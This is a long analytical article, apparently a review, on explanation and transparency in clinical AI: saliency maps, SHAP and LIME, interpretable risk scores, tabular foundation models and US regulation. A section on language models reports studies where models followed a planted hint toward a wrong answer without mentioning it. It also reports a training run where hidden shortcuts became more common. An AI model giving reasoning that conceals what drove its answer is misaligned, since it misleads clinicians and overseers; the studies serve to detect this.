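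Rudin recommends building interpretable models from the start, and she doubts that this usually reduces accuracy. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) accept much of her criticism of post-hoc explanations but not her solution. They say such explanations give users "ersatz understanding", a false impression of having seen inside the black box. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that using approximate explanations to trace a mistake may lead an investigator further from its source. Yet they would accept an unexplained black box for a task such as detecting abnormal heart rhythms, provided that it performs well when its intended users operate it. Doctors already prescribe drugs based on trials whose details many of them do not know. Babic and colleagues prefer interpretable models where fairness requires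 the rules to be known in advance, for example when allocating scarce dialysis machines.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) criticise explanations of single predictions, which they call a "false hope". As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, post-hoc methods can help people study how a model behaves in general, but users often cannot judge whether an explanation for an individual patient is sensible and rely on intuition instead.

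### What partial explanations are good for

Cinà and colleagues reply that this objection applies mainly to images. When a map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the network recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. Body mass index and glucose mean the same thing to the doctor whatever the model does with them. This is partly right. If someone types a potassium of 60 instead of 6.0, and that value accounts for most of the patient's predicted risk, a SHAP chart will expose the error at once. But familiar names do not reveal how the model combined the inputs, as the two models with identical arrows show.

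The case that explanations help developers is stronger. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online messages about Christianity and atheism and correctly classified 94% of the messages held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. On a new set of websites about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57%. A version trained on cleaned data scored 89% on the held-back messages and 69% on the websites, so a developer who compared only the held-back scores would have chosen the version that did worse on the websites.

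They also deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted the model after seeing its predictions, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After they saw which parts of each photograph had mattered, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so some of the change may have come from taking a second look. The model's fault was also the kind that heat maps show best, because it relied on a visible object in the wrong part of the picture.

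Cinà and colleagues think that post-hoc explanations could let a team discard a clinically implausible model before the expense of a trial. They compare the misuse of explanations to the misuse of p-values, which has led to calls for better training rather than an end to significance tests. Mittelstadt and colleagues liken these explanations to Newtonian physics, which engineers can use safely because they know that it fails at very high speeds and very small scales. They consider a local approximation useful in the same way, provided its users know where it fails, but they wrote in 2019 that the field generally avoided testing for that.

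### Heat maps against radiologists and random networks

The largest gap in the evidence has since narrowed for chest X-rays. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) tested seven saliency methods on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference, and three others outlined it independently to show how well humans agree. One measure was overlap, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. If a map marks 300 pixels, the reference marks 200 and they share 100, the overlap is 100/400, or 0.25.

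Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference was on average 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists. Its hottest point also fell inside the reference outline 29% less often than the point those radiologists picked. The gap was widest for small or irregular findings, and for lung lesions the overlap was 76% lower. The maps outlined consolidation better than the radiologists did, with more than twice their overlap. For pacemakers, tubes and other devices, the network's AUROC was 0.97, but the hottest point lay on the device in only about 36% of cases.

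The study could not tell whether such a miss occurred because the map poorly represented a network that did use the device, or because the network recognised these patients by something else in the image. In the second case, the map would be faithful, and its disagreement with the radiologists would be a valuable warning.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned by replacing its trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that explains what the network learned should then change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise individual images. Guided Backprop still highlighted plausible parts of each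 picture. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. A doctor would find outlines of the heart and ribs convincing whether or not the network had learned any medicine.

These checks are less conclusive than they first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, and according to the paper, these tests give no reason to prefer plain gradients to it. When an image shows a single object on an empty background, a trained and a random network may both highlight that object because there is little else to highlight.

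Developers who try several explanation methods often get conflicting results. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists had met conflicting explanations in their daily work. Measures of an explanation's quality also conflict. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* tested maps on chest X-rays by keeping only the regions each map ranked highest and measuring how well the network's prediction was preserved. Guided Integrated Gradients scored highest, at 0.735. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 for a random selection of regions, although it had agreed best with radiologists in another study, which used a different test and different networks. Grad-CAM's maps had also looked more focused by eye than those of Guided Integrated Gradients, so the paper advises caution with the measure.

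Few developers of clinical models run any such test. Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed 193 cancer-imaging studies and found that about half validated their explanations. Of the studies that did, more than half relied on the opinion of experts or users alone, and only ten relied on quantitative measures. Expert opinion is a weak test of faithfulness, because an expert can recognise a plausible explanation but cannot see what the network did.

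### Written reasons from language models

Large language models can write explanations in plain English, which seems to make all these methods unnecessary. A doctor can ask for a diagnosis and receive a paragraph that discusses the murmur, the fever and the blood tests before naming endocarditis. Developers call this step-by-step text a chain of thought when the model writes it before the answer.

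Readable reasoning does not make the model transparent in any of the three senses. The reasoning is part of the model's output, and a person would have to do billions of calculations with the model's weights to produce it. Those weights have no meaning that a person can state, and, unlike an item in 2HELPS2B, a sentence about the murmur makes no fixed contribution to the diagnosis. Training also does not lead to a unique best solution.

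A language model's written reasoning can influence its answer, because the model produces each word from all the words before it. But the last step of a strict concept bottleneck model receives only the scores for the named findings, while a language model has the entire question available when it writes its answer. It can use a fact left out of the reasoning or ignore one emphasized in it.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines reasoning as faithful to the extent that its steps match how the model arrived at the answer. Researchers cannot determine this directly from the model's weights, so they look for inconsistent behaviour. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" when asked whether a certain river lies south of a salt flat, and "no" again when asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river. It gave a different argument for each answer,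 and at least one of the arguments was wrong. Something other than geography probably determined the answer.

### Removing reasons and planting hints

Medical researchers have begun to run similar tests. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) describes two from 2025. In the first, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". Every model's accuracy fell substantially, which suggests that the models relied partly on familiar patterns. In the second, a benchmark named MedOmni-45° that uses seven kinds of misleading hint, no model combined good performance with safe handling of the hints.

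Afolabi and colleagues tested three language models on 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. ChatGPT-5 answered 92% correctly, Claude 4.1 Opus 86% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89%. For each step of a model's reasoning, the researchers then blacked out the corresponding part of the question and asked the model again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

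They also report that deletions "rescued" wrong answers at a higher rate than they damaged right ones, and take this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. That comparison is fragile because ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to rescue. Its overall accuracy fell by two points, so the deletions spoiled more answers than they corrected. The 10% figure is also consistent with faithful reasoning. If a patient has three classic signs of a disease, removing any one of them should leave a good doctor's diagnosis unchanged. Deleting one step at a time cannot distinguish a reason the model ignored from one that other reasons could replace. Masking one of two nodules has the same limitation.

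The experiment with hints is harder to dismiss. Afolabi and colleagues added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. Claude chose that option in 80% of cases, ChatGPT in 74% and Gemini in 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while the other two almost never did. A doctor reading an explanation that omitted the hint would have seen a medical argument for a wrong answer and no sign of what had prompted it. In a hospital, a referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis could act as such a hint. The position of the correct option in earlier examples had almost no effect.

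Some researchers argue that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a paper with this claim in its title. The steps the model writes may well have contributed to its answer. But a clinician who wants to know why the model chose a wrong diagnosis most needs the step it left out.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six mostly smaller models to name the main clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 MedQA questions. They removed each concept from the question in turn and counted it as necessary if the answer changed. Only 23.3% of the concepts were necessary by this test. One question described a newborn whose mother had taken lithium and who had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone,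 a result of DiGeorge syndrome. Removing the facial features did not change its answer, but removing the heart defect did.

Concepts passed more often when the answer was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. An explanation at least as likely is that easy questions contain several sufficient clues, so removing one does not change the answer, whereas an unsure model may change its answer after any edit. The least accurate of the six models gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs of an unchanged question. In the newborn case, rewording the question changed GPT-4o-mini's answer in one of three attempts. Some concepts may therefore have passed because the model's answers were unstable, rather than because it used those concepts in its reasoning.

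Two models agreed on the answer 81% of the time, on average, but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. Bolla and colleagues warn against treating matching answers as confirmation. The warning is sensible, although overlap between repeated runs of the same model was just as low, at 3% to 14%. The low overlap may therefore partly reflect different wording for the same idea.

A newer design tests images and written rationales together. *A Rationale-Conditioned Image-Contrast Audit of OCT Dependence in Vision-Language Models* applies it to models that predict from a retinal scan how an eye disease will respond to treatment. The model first writes a rationale from the real scan. It then gives two scores with that rationale held fixed, one with the real scan and one with a plain grey image. If the scores match, the scan contributed nothing beyond what the rationale already conveyed. The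 test cannot measure the scan's total influence, because the rationale itself came from the scan.

All these experiments cover narrow tasks, and those on MedQA have a short list of answers to choose from. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) finds that medicine still lacks a test of faithfulness for free-text advice about a patient over time. It also argues that graders cannot infer faithfulness from a correct and complete answer, since only an experiment that changes something can show what the answer depended on. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* reports the same lack of testing in its field.

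Training a model to write more acceptable reasons may make those reasons less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which an accidental penalty on written reasoning reduced the shortcuts the model discussed openly, while shortcuts it did not mention became more common.

Clinicians can still treat a model's written reasons as claims to check. *From principles to practice* recommends linking each generated statement, where feasible, to a source such as a dated laboratory result, and keeping retrieved text visibly separate from the model's synthesis. If a model recommends stopping a drug because the patient's potassium was 6.1 at 7 a.m., the doctor can open the result and decide whether it justifies doing so. This check works even if the potassium had no influence on the recommendation, but it will not reveal relevant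 facts the model left out.

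## What transparency costs in accuracy

A hospital that distrusts post-hoc explanations can use a transparent model instead, if that model predicts well enough. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy the hospital would lose by doing so, and how much it should be willing to lose.

### Rudin and London on the trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables of named variables such as age, laboratory values and diagnoses. She writes that once developers have prepared such data well, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between complex models (neural networks, boosted trees, random forests) and much simpler ones (logistic regression, short lists of rules). One reason to expect this is that when very many models fit the records almost equally well (a large Rashomon set), some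 of them are probably simple.

Rudin argues that interpreting a model also helps developers improve the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly, and the most accurate models turned out to be sparse. A comparison on a fixed data set leaves out this benefit. But developers can also find faults in the data by examining a black box, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they used LIME to find that a text classifier relied on message headers.

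In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without knowing for certain why it helps. They accept such treatments because patients do better on them. London argues that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a hospital that gives up accuracy for an explanation may harm patients and gain little. He thinks hospitals should ask for evidence that the model is accurate at the task in question.

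Lipton similarly worries that a transparent model may win doctors' trust in the short term but hold back the longer-term goal of better care. He writes that developers who give up predictive power should make sure they have a good reason and are not just yielding to an institution's prejudice against new methods.

Rudin and London could both be right, because she is mostly estimating the size of the accuracy gap and he is saying what to do if there is one. London's comparison with drugs supports his argument less than it seems to, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients, whereas a test on held-back records measures how well a model reproduces those records. The pneumonia models scored well partly because they had learned that asthma lowers risk. If hospitals applied London's standard strictly, they would have to reject most black boxes too, since few developers have tested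 one in a clinic.

### Mortality scores for intensive care

Zhu, Tian, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, tried to close the accuracy gap in predicting which intensive care patients will die in hospital. Their program, GroupFasterRisk, extends FasterRisk. It divides each measurement into ranges and gives each range a whole number of points. Developers can cap the number of measurements and require the points for any measurement to only rise or only fall as its value increases.

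On one 15-variable score card, an age over 80 adds 13 points, mechanical ventilation adds 9, and a urea level above 64 mg/dL adds 7. A patient with only these points has a total of 29 and a risk of 1.5%. The risk is 12.7% at 50 points and 50% at 67 points.

Zhu and colleagues trained the scores on 30,238 patients from MIMIC-III, which covers one Boston hospital from 2001 to 2012. They tested them on roughly 100,000 patients from eICU, a database of intensive care units across the United States in 2014 and 2015. The Boston hospital did not contribute to eICU. OASIS, SAPS II and APACHE IVa are established severity scores. The last column shows observed deaths divided by the deaths each score predicted, so 1 is ideal.

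| Score | Variables | AUROC, MIMIC-III | AUROC, eICU | Observed ÷ predicted deaths, eICU (women, men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 | 0.99, 1.03 |
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 | 0.92, 0.94 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 | 1.00, 1.05 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.53, 0.52 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 | 1.00, 1.06 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | not computable | 0.873 | 0.80, 0.82 |

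The 15-variable score beat SAPS II, and the 40-variable score came within 0.009 of APACHE IVa's AUROC with less than a third as many variables. That gap means that in 1,000 random pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, APACHE IVa would give the patient who died the higher risk in about nine more pairs.

For a rough estimate of how many patients this affects, suppose that the scores of survivors and of patients who died follow bell curves of equal width, and that a unit sets its alarm so that 10% of survivors trigger it. APACHE IVa would then flag about 63 of every 100 patients who later die, and the 40-variable score about 61. The two extra patients would benefit only if doctors could do more for them. Under the same assumptions, replacing OASIS with the new ten-variable score would raise the number flagged from 47 to 56. A unit that uses OASIS would therefore gain far more from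 a better point score than it would lose by choosing the 40-variable score over APACHE IVa.

APACHE IVa's small lead also assumes that all 142 values are correct. Rudin notes that if staff mistype 1% of entries for COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items, more than half of the forms will contain an error. At the same error rate, 76% of patients would have at least one wrong value among 142 variables, compared with 14% for 15 variables. Software that reads the values from the hospital record avoids typing errors, but some measurements will still be missing.

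Zhu and colleagues also compared their scores with machine-learning models on MIMIC-III. They describe the scores as performing on a par with black boxes, which is fair because the differences were small, but a random forest had the highest AUROC. The forest contained about a million parameters, while the GroupFasterRisk models had at most 82. The comparison did not extend to eICU, so it doesn't show whether the forest would have kept its lead at other hospitals.

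The loss of accuracy also depends on which form of transparency a hospital wants. The 40-variable score is decomposable, because each range has a meaning and a number of points, but few nurses would add it up by hand. Cutting it to ten variables makes it far easier to simulate, but lowers the AUROC by 0.045 on the Boston data and by only 0.020 on eICU. Some of the extra variables' benefit in Boston apparently did not carry over to other hospitals.

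### A fall-risk score with new points

Nurses at many hospitals fill in the Johns Hopkins Fall Risk Assessment Tool every shift. It has 18 yes-or-no items, and experts chose the points for each. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) kept the items and the cut-offs but used a computer to choose new points. They did not allow negative points, and within categories such as age, a more serious level had to score at least as high as a milder one. They used data from about 54,000 admissions to three hospitals.

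| Model | AUROC with the 18 items | AUROC with 22 further variables |
|---|---|---|
| Original points | 0.86 | – |
| New points | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.93 | 0.94 |

At the lower cut-off, the original tool and the new score with the extra variables both identified 95% of high-risk admissions. The original tool also flagged 46% of low-risk admissions, while the new score flagged 33%. Having 13 fewer false alarms per 100 low-risk admissions would spare nurses many unnecessary precautions. Keeping the score additive lowered its AUROC by 0.03 compared with boosted trees.

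All these figures depend on how the study defined "high risk". Falls are rare, and nurses try to prevent them, so Ganjkhanloo and colleagues defined risk by the precautions patients received. Patients were at high risk if staff had repeatedly used at least six targeted measures, such as bed alarms or constant observation, within three days. Low-risk patients had received no more than one. XGBoost's lead is therefore in predicting the precautions nurses already take. The researchers also left most patients in between out of the comparison, which makes the two groups easier to separate.

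In the published counts, 498 admissions had a recorded fall. The original points rated 183 of them as high risk, and the new points with the extra variables rated 249. But the number of admissions without a fall that were rated high risk also rose, from about 7,100 to about 12,900. Out of every 1,000 admissions rated high risk, 25 had a recorded fall under the original points and 19 under the new ones. The gain in AUROC is therefore weak evidence of better fall prevention. This does not prove that the new score is worse, because precautions may have prevented some falls.

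Under the new points, a fall in the six months before admission adds 0 points instead of 5, a surprising change that any nurse could spot by reading the list of 18 numbers. Perhaps other items, such as an unsteady gait, already cover that risk, or perhaps the precautions that define the label depend little on a patient's history. XGBoost may have learned something equally odd, but nobody could find it by reading such a list.

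### Structured records in 2026

The strongest new competitors on structured data are tabular foundation models. The best known, TabPFN, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Its developers trained it on millions of artificial tables. It takes a hospital's labelled records and a new patient's data as input and returns a prediction without further training. It is a black box, and none of its weights corresponds to a particular clinical finding.

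*Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN with twelve older methods on twelve tasks, mostly about cancer. The best older method beat TabPFN on ten tasks, usually by less than 0.02 in AUROC. Choosing the best of twelve after seeing the scores gives the older methods an advantage. The result also gives little support for transparent models, because the older method that won was always a boosted ensemble or a random forest, never logistic regression.

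In comparisons that report logistic regression separately, the accuracy gap between it and other models ranges from none to large. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used eight data sets from one Chinese hospital. On the first, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.831, against 0.887 for TabPFN. On the second, it had 0.785, against 0.786 for the best model, a boosted ensemble. On the fifth, it had 0.887, against 0.901 for TabPFN.

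*Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) tests models on nine small or medium-sized classification data sets. On eight of them, TabPFN scored at most 0.016 higher than logistic regression, and on two of those eight it scored lower. On the ninth, a kidney disease set, TabPFN scored 0.818 and logistic regression 0.688. Boosted trees had clearer leads over logistic regression on two of the other sets, scoring 0.784 against 0.727 for COVID-19 and 0.677 against 0.630 for diabetes. On two large intensive care databases, boosted trees were still among the strong models, while several specialised neural networks ranked below logistic regression.

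Small samples make such gaps hard to interpret. *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN* reports 0.822 for TabPFN and 0.728 for logistic regression with the same ten inputs, but states that the sample is too small for firm conclusions. In *RAD-TFM* (2026), logistic regression trailed TabPFN by 0.072 on one version of a small heart-scan data set and by 0.007 on another.

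A transparent model falls behind when the outcome depends on combinations of inputs that it cannot represent. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when interactions among many inputs dominate, but stay competitive on tabular data, particularly on small data sets. A foundation model may also be more complex than the task requires. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced all but one of the transformer blocks in TabPFN-3 with a single linear step, and its AUROC on MIMIC-III fell by only 0.009. The shortened model is still a black box, but the result suggests that most of TabPFN-3's depth contributed little to its accuracy.

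Rudin's claim often holds on structured clinical records, but not always. Many accuracy gaps are below 0.02, some are around 0.05, and a few are larger. A developer cannot tell in advance how large the gap will be on a new task.

### Images, waveforms and free text

Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. Point scores and additive models cannot work from pixels, so researchers usually compare an ordinary network with one in which only the last step is readable. Even if these two networks were equally accurate, that would not show that a fully transparent model could be as accurate.

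How much accuracy a model loses by having a readable last step depends on whether its named findings cover what the task needs. The knee model of Koh and colleagues lost no accuracy, and the mammogram model of Barnett and colleagues lost 0.03 in AUROC. In the most recent test, by Espinosa Zarlenga in 2026, the strict bottleneck was 25 percentage points less accurate than the hybrid with unnamed scores. A radiology model with a short list of findings could lose as much if the list omits findings that matter for the task.

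A transparent model for waveforms can leave the difficult step of reading the signal to people, as 2HELPS2B does with the EEG. Software that works from the raw signal needs either a neural network to read it or inputs so heavily engineered that they lose their meaning.

The accuracy gap between transparent and opaque models is widest for free text, because a point score cannot take text as input. The language models that Afolabi and colleagues tested in 2026 answered about nine in ten written exam questions correctly. An additive model or point score could not process those questions unless someone first turned each case into a table. A hospital could have a language model extract the facts from a doctor's notes and pass them to a point score. Clinicians could check the extracted facts against the notes, but the score would not include any facts the language model missed.

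### Why comparisons mislead

Developers can make either transparent models or black boxes look better by comparing them with a weak opponent. SAPS II dates from 1993, so beating it is little evidence about today's black boxes. Critics of transparency often use plain logistic regression as the only transparent model. *XNNTab* (2025) shows how much this choice matters on non-clinical data. On one data set, logistic regression had an F1 score of 0.358 and boosted trees 0.974, but a single decision tree, which is also transparent, scored 0.932.

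The three clinical benchmarks from 2026 have this weakness, because none included an explainable boosting machine or any other modern additive model. Billa and colleagues' January 2026 benchmark of interpretable methods did include such models, but it contained no black boxes. Across its 79 yes-or-no prediction tasks, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, naive Bayes (a simple probability model) did badly, and the other methods' results largely overlapped. No property of the data sets reliably predicted which method would do best, so developers have to try several. Testing the best transparent models and the best black boxes on the same clinical tasks would show much more directly how much accuracy is lost by choosing a transparent model.

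Poor tuning can have the same effect as choosing a weak model for comparison. In the study by Wu, Qi and colleagues, a neural network called TabNet had an AUROC of 0.350 on the first data set. Reversing its predictions would have given 0.650, so the result reflects the set-up more than the abilities of neural networks. In the fall-risk study, the researchers chose XGBoost's settings through preliminary exploration, and a more thorough search might have widened its lead. Shaktah and colleagues list 21 earlier clinical comparisons involving TabPFN. Seven favoured TabPFN, seven favoured older methods, and in seven the result depended on the task. They suspect that differences in data preparation and tuning explain as much of this variation as the models do.

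Many comparisons report only the AUROC, which does not measure errors in the predicted risks. SAPS II and the ten-variable GroupFasterRisk score both had an AUROC of 0.844 on eICU, yet SAPS II predicted almost twice as many deaths as occurred. Families given its estimates would have been far too pessimistic. APACHE IVa had the best AUROC in that comparison and still predicted over a fifth more deaths than occurred. Hospitals can easily correct such errors by recalibrating a score on their own patients, so a fair comparison would recalibrate every model first.

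A model can also have a good AUROC and still lead to poor decisions. On the third data set of Wu, Qi and colleagues, TabPFN had clearly the best AUROC, at 0.846. At the threshold they used, it identified 7.7% of the patients who had the outcome, and logistic regression identified 6.5%. Both models would need a lower threshold to be much use for finding patients at risk.

The most serious omission is a test at another hospital. In *Predicting persistent fever in patients with cancer receiving antibiotics*, the models kept their performance at a second centre, but other models have not. Even within one hospital, the boosted trees for ICU discharge lost most of their lead over logistic regression on later patients. *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model* reports an AUROC of 0.964 on held-out patients from the original hospital, 0.925 on later patients there, and 0.858 at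 a different hospital. The drop of 0.106 between the two hospitals is larger than most of the gaps between transparent models and black boxes on structured records, and a study at a single hospital cannot show which kind of model would lose more accuracy elsewhere.

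## What regulators require clinicians to be able to review

In the United States and the European Union, the law usually lets a hospital use either a transparent model or a black box. The main rules on clinical software do not mention simulatability or decomposability, and in policy documents, "algorithmic transparency" usually means publicly disclosing facts about a model. Some rules do require that clinicians be able to review or interpret a model's output, which is easier with some forms of transparency than with others.

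### The American exemption for reviewable software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and the legal definition of a device can include software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision support that meets all four of these criteria:

1. The software does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
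2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Developers have to meet the fourth criterion only if they want the exemption. A developer who prefers to keep a model's workings secret can still sell it as a device, under FDA oversight.

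FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January 2026, sets out the agency's current interpretation of the statute. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, it replaced a 6 January version, which had replaced the 2022 guidance. The 29 January version made only a minor correction about time-critical decisions. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the statute in other ways.

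For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers give clinicians four kinds of information. None of them requires a whole model to be transparent.

| What the clinician should receive | Closest form of transparency |
|---|---|
| The intended use, users and patients | None (this is disclosure) |
| The required inputs, their relevance and how to obtain them | Part of decomposability |
| A plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results | None (this is disclosure) |
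| Facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected values, and how the logic applied to them | Decomposability or simulatability, for a single prediction |

The description of the method should include the general approach, such as an expert panel or machine learning. It need not cover whether training reaches a unique best solution, so algorithmic transparency is not part of the test.

### Three models under the test

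One of FDA's examples is software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for heart strain. Because it gives a single output rather than a list of options, it does not strictly meet the third criterion. FDA still does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A developer could build the cardiovascular software as a point score, an additive model or a neural network.

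The point score could meet the review requirement most easily, because its software could display each item, the points and the total beside a table of risks, and a clinician could recompute the result in seconds. The developer would still have to describe the validation and the patients in the training data.

An additive model could display the value from each of its four curves. The recommendation about missing data matters more here than the mathematics. In records like the pneumonia database, a zero could mean that a result was normal or that it was missing, and software that relied on such records could not show a clinician which was true.

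FDA does not exclude neural networks. It lists machine learning among the acceptable approaches and wants developers to explain the basis of a recommendation "regardless of the complexity of the software". But a network could still be classed as a device, as one of FDA's examples shows. The software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developer discloses that it learned from 100,000 cases at ten sites. FDA classes it as a device because the developer does not adequately identify the inputs, and does not describe how the cases were spread across sites and patient groups or give the key variables behind each recommendation.

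The first two gaps are easy to fill for any model. For a neural network, the key variables would have to come from a post-hoc explanation such as SHAP, which may not show how the network combined them. The guidance does not say whether such an explanation is enough, so the network's status is the least certain of the three.

In FDA's example of software that passes, the software lists follow-up options for a patient with chronic lung disease based on age and average daily steps. It shows the patient's figures beside those of similar patients and reports how many days of step data are missing. FDA does not say what kind of model the software uses.

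A model's inputs or purpose can make it a device however transparent it is, as more of FDA's examples show.

| Software function | Why it is a device |
|---|---|
| Scores a radiologist's report to decide whether a suspected stroke patient should receive a drug | It directs treatment, and the decision is urgent |
| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | The prediction is for the immediate future |
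| Analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration | Repeated readings form a pattern, and the warning is urgent |
| Checks readings from a continuous glucose monitor for low blood sugar | Repeated readings form a pattern, and the warning is urgent |
| Detects abnormalities in a medical image | It analyses an image |

The stroke algorithm would still be a device even if it were as simple as a six-item point score. The hypoglycaemia rule of De La Cruz and colleagues, which a person can compute by hand, would fail both because it uses a glucose sensor and because it advises patients instead of professionals. Concept bottleneck models and prototype networks for X-rays or mammograms would fail the first criterion even though their last step is readable.

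The seizure score 2HELPS2B is a borderline case. If a neurologist reads the EEG and types in the findings, the software works from medical information, since those findings are similar to a professionally annotated electrocardiogram report. Software that detects the discharges on its own is a device because it analyses a signal. Even the version that relies on a neurologist might be a device, because its developers trained the score to predict seizures within 24 hours.

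FDA treats software for urgent uses as a device because it considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. This reasoning applies even to point scores, which are popular in emergencies because people can check them quickly. The quick check covers only the arithmetic, but FDA's idea of a "basis" includes the validation study, and a clinician treating a stroke patient has no time to consider whether that study included similar patients.

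### Source attributes and their removal

Many predictive tools reach US clinicians through the electronic health record. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for record software, and hospitals rely on certified products to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC's HTI-1 rule required developers of certified software to publish, by 31 December 2024, "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supplied.

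HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of these 31 attributes, including a tool's developer and funding source, its intended and out-of-scope uses, descriptions of the training and test data, and whether the tool uses particular demographic data. Users had to be able to access a plain-language description from within the software. People came to call the result a "model card", which the California Attorney General (2026) compared to a nutrition label in a February letter.

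The rule required none of the three forms of transparency. A developer could complete the card for a neural network as easily as for a point score, since the attributes describe where a model came from and how well it performs, not how it calculates a prediction. The definition of a predictive tool also did not depend on complexity. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes it as covering models that "derive relationships from training data". The definition would therefore cover the version of the Johns Hopkins fall-risk score with points fitted by computer but not the original, whose points came from experts, even though nurses would fill in the same 18 items for both.

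ONC has now removed the requirement. In December 2025 it proposed to "fully remove" the model cards and drop 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The final rule, HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. It drops only 14 criteria (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still removes the model cards, along with a duty on developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Both removals take effect on 28 December 2026, so the old requirements are still formally in force in early December.

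Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms falls under FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters objected that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that buy tools and oversee their safety.

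That objection is strong. A committee choosing between two products needs a description of the test data, even if a physician deciding on a discharge has little use for it. That few clinicians read the cards at the bedside is poor evidence that the cards were useless. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises, but a small hospital may have little power to insist.

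Nonalgorithmic also argues that the rule against discrimination is now the only federal minimum for tools outside FDA's device review. This is slightly overstated, because a developer who relies on the Cures Act exemption must still enable clinicians to review the basis of each recommendation. FDA's guidance on how to do this covers much of what was on the card, but it is not binding, and a developer who considers a product exempt can sell it without FDA clearance.

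### A disclosed black box and a secret point score

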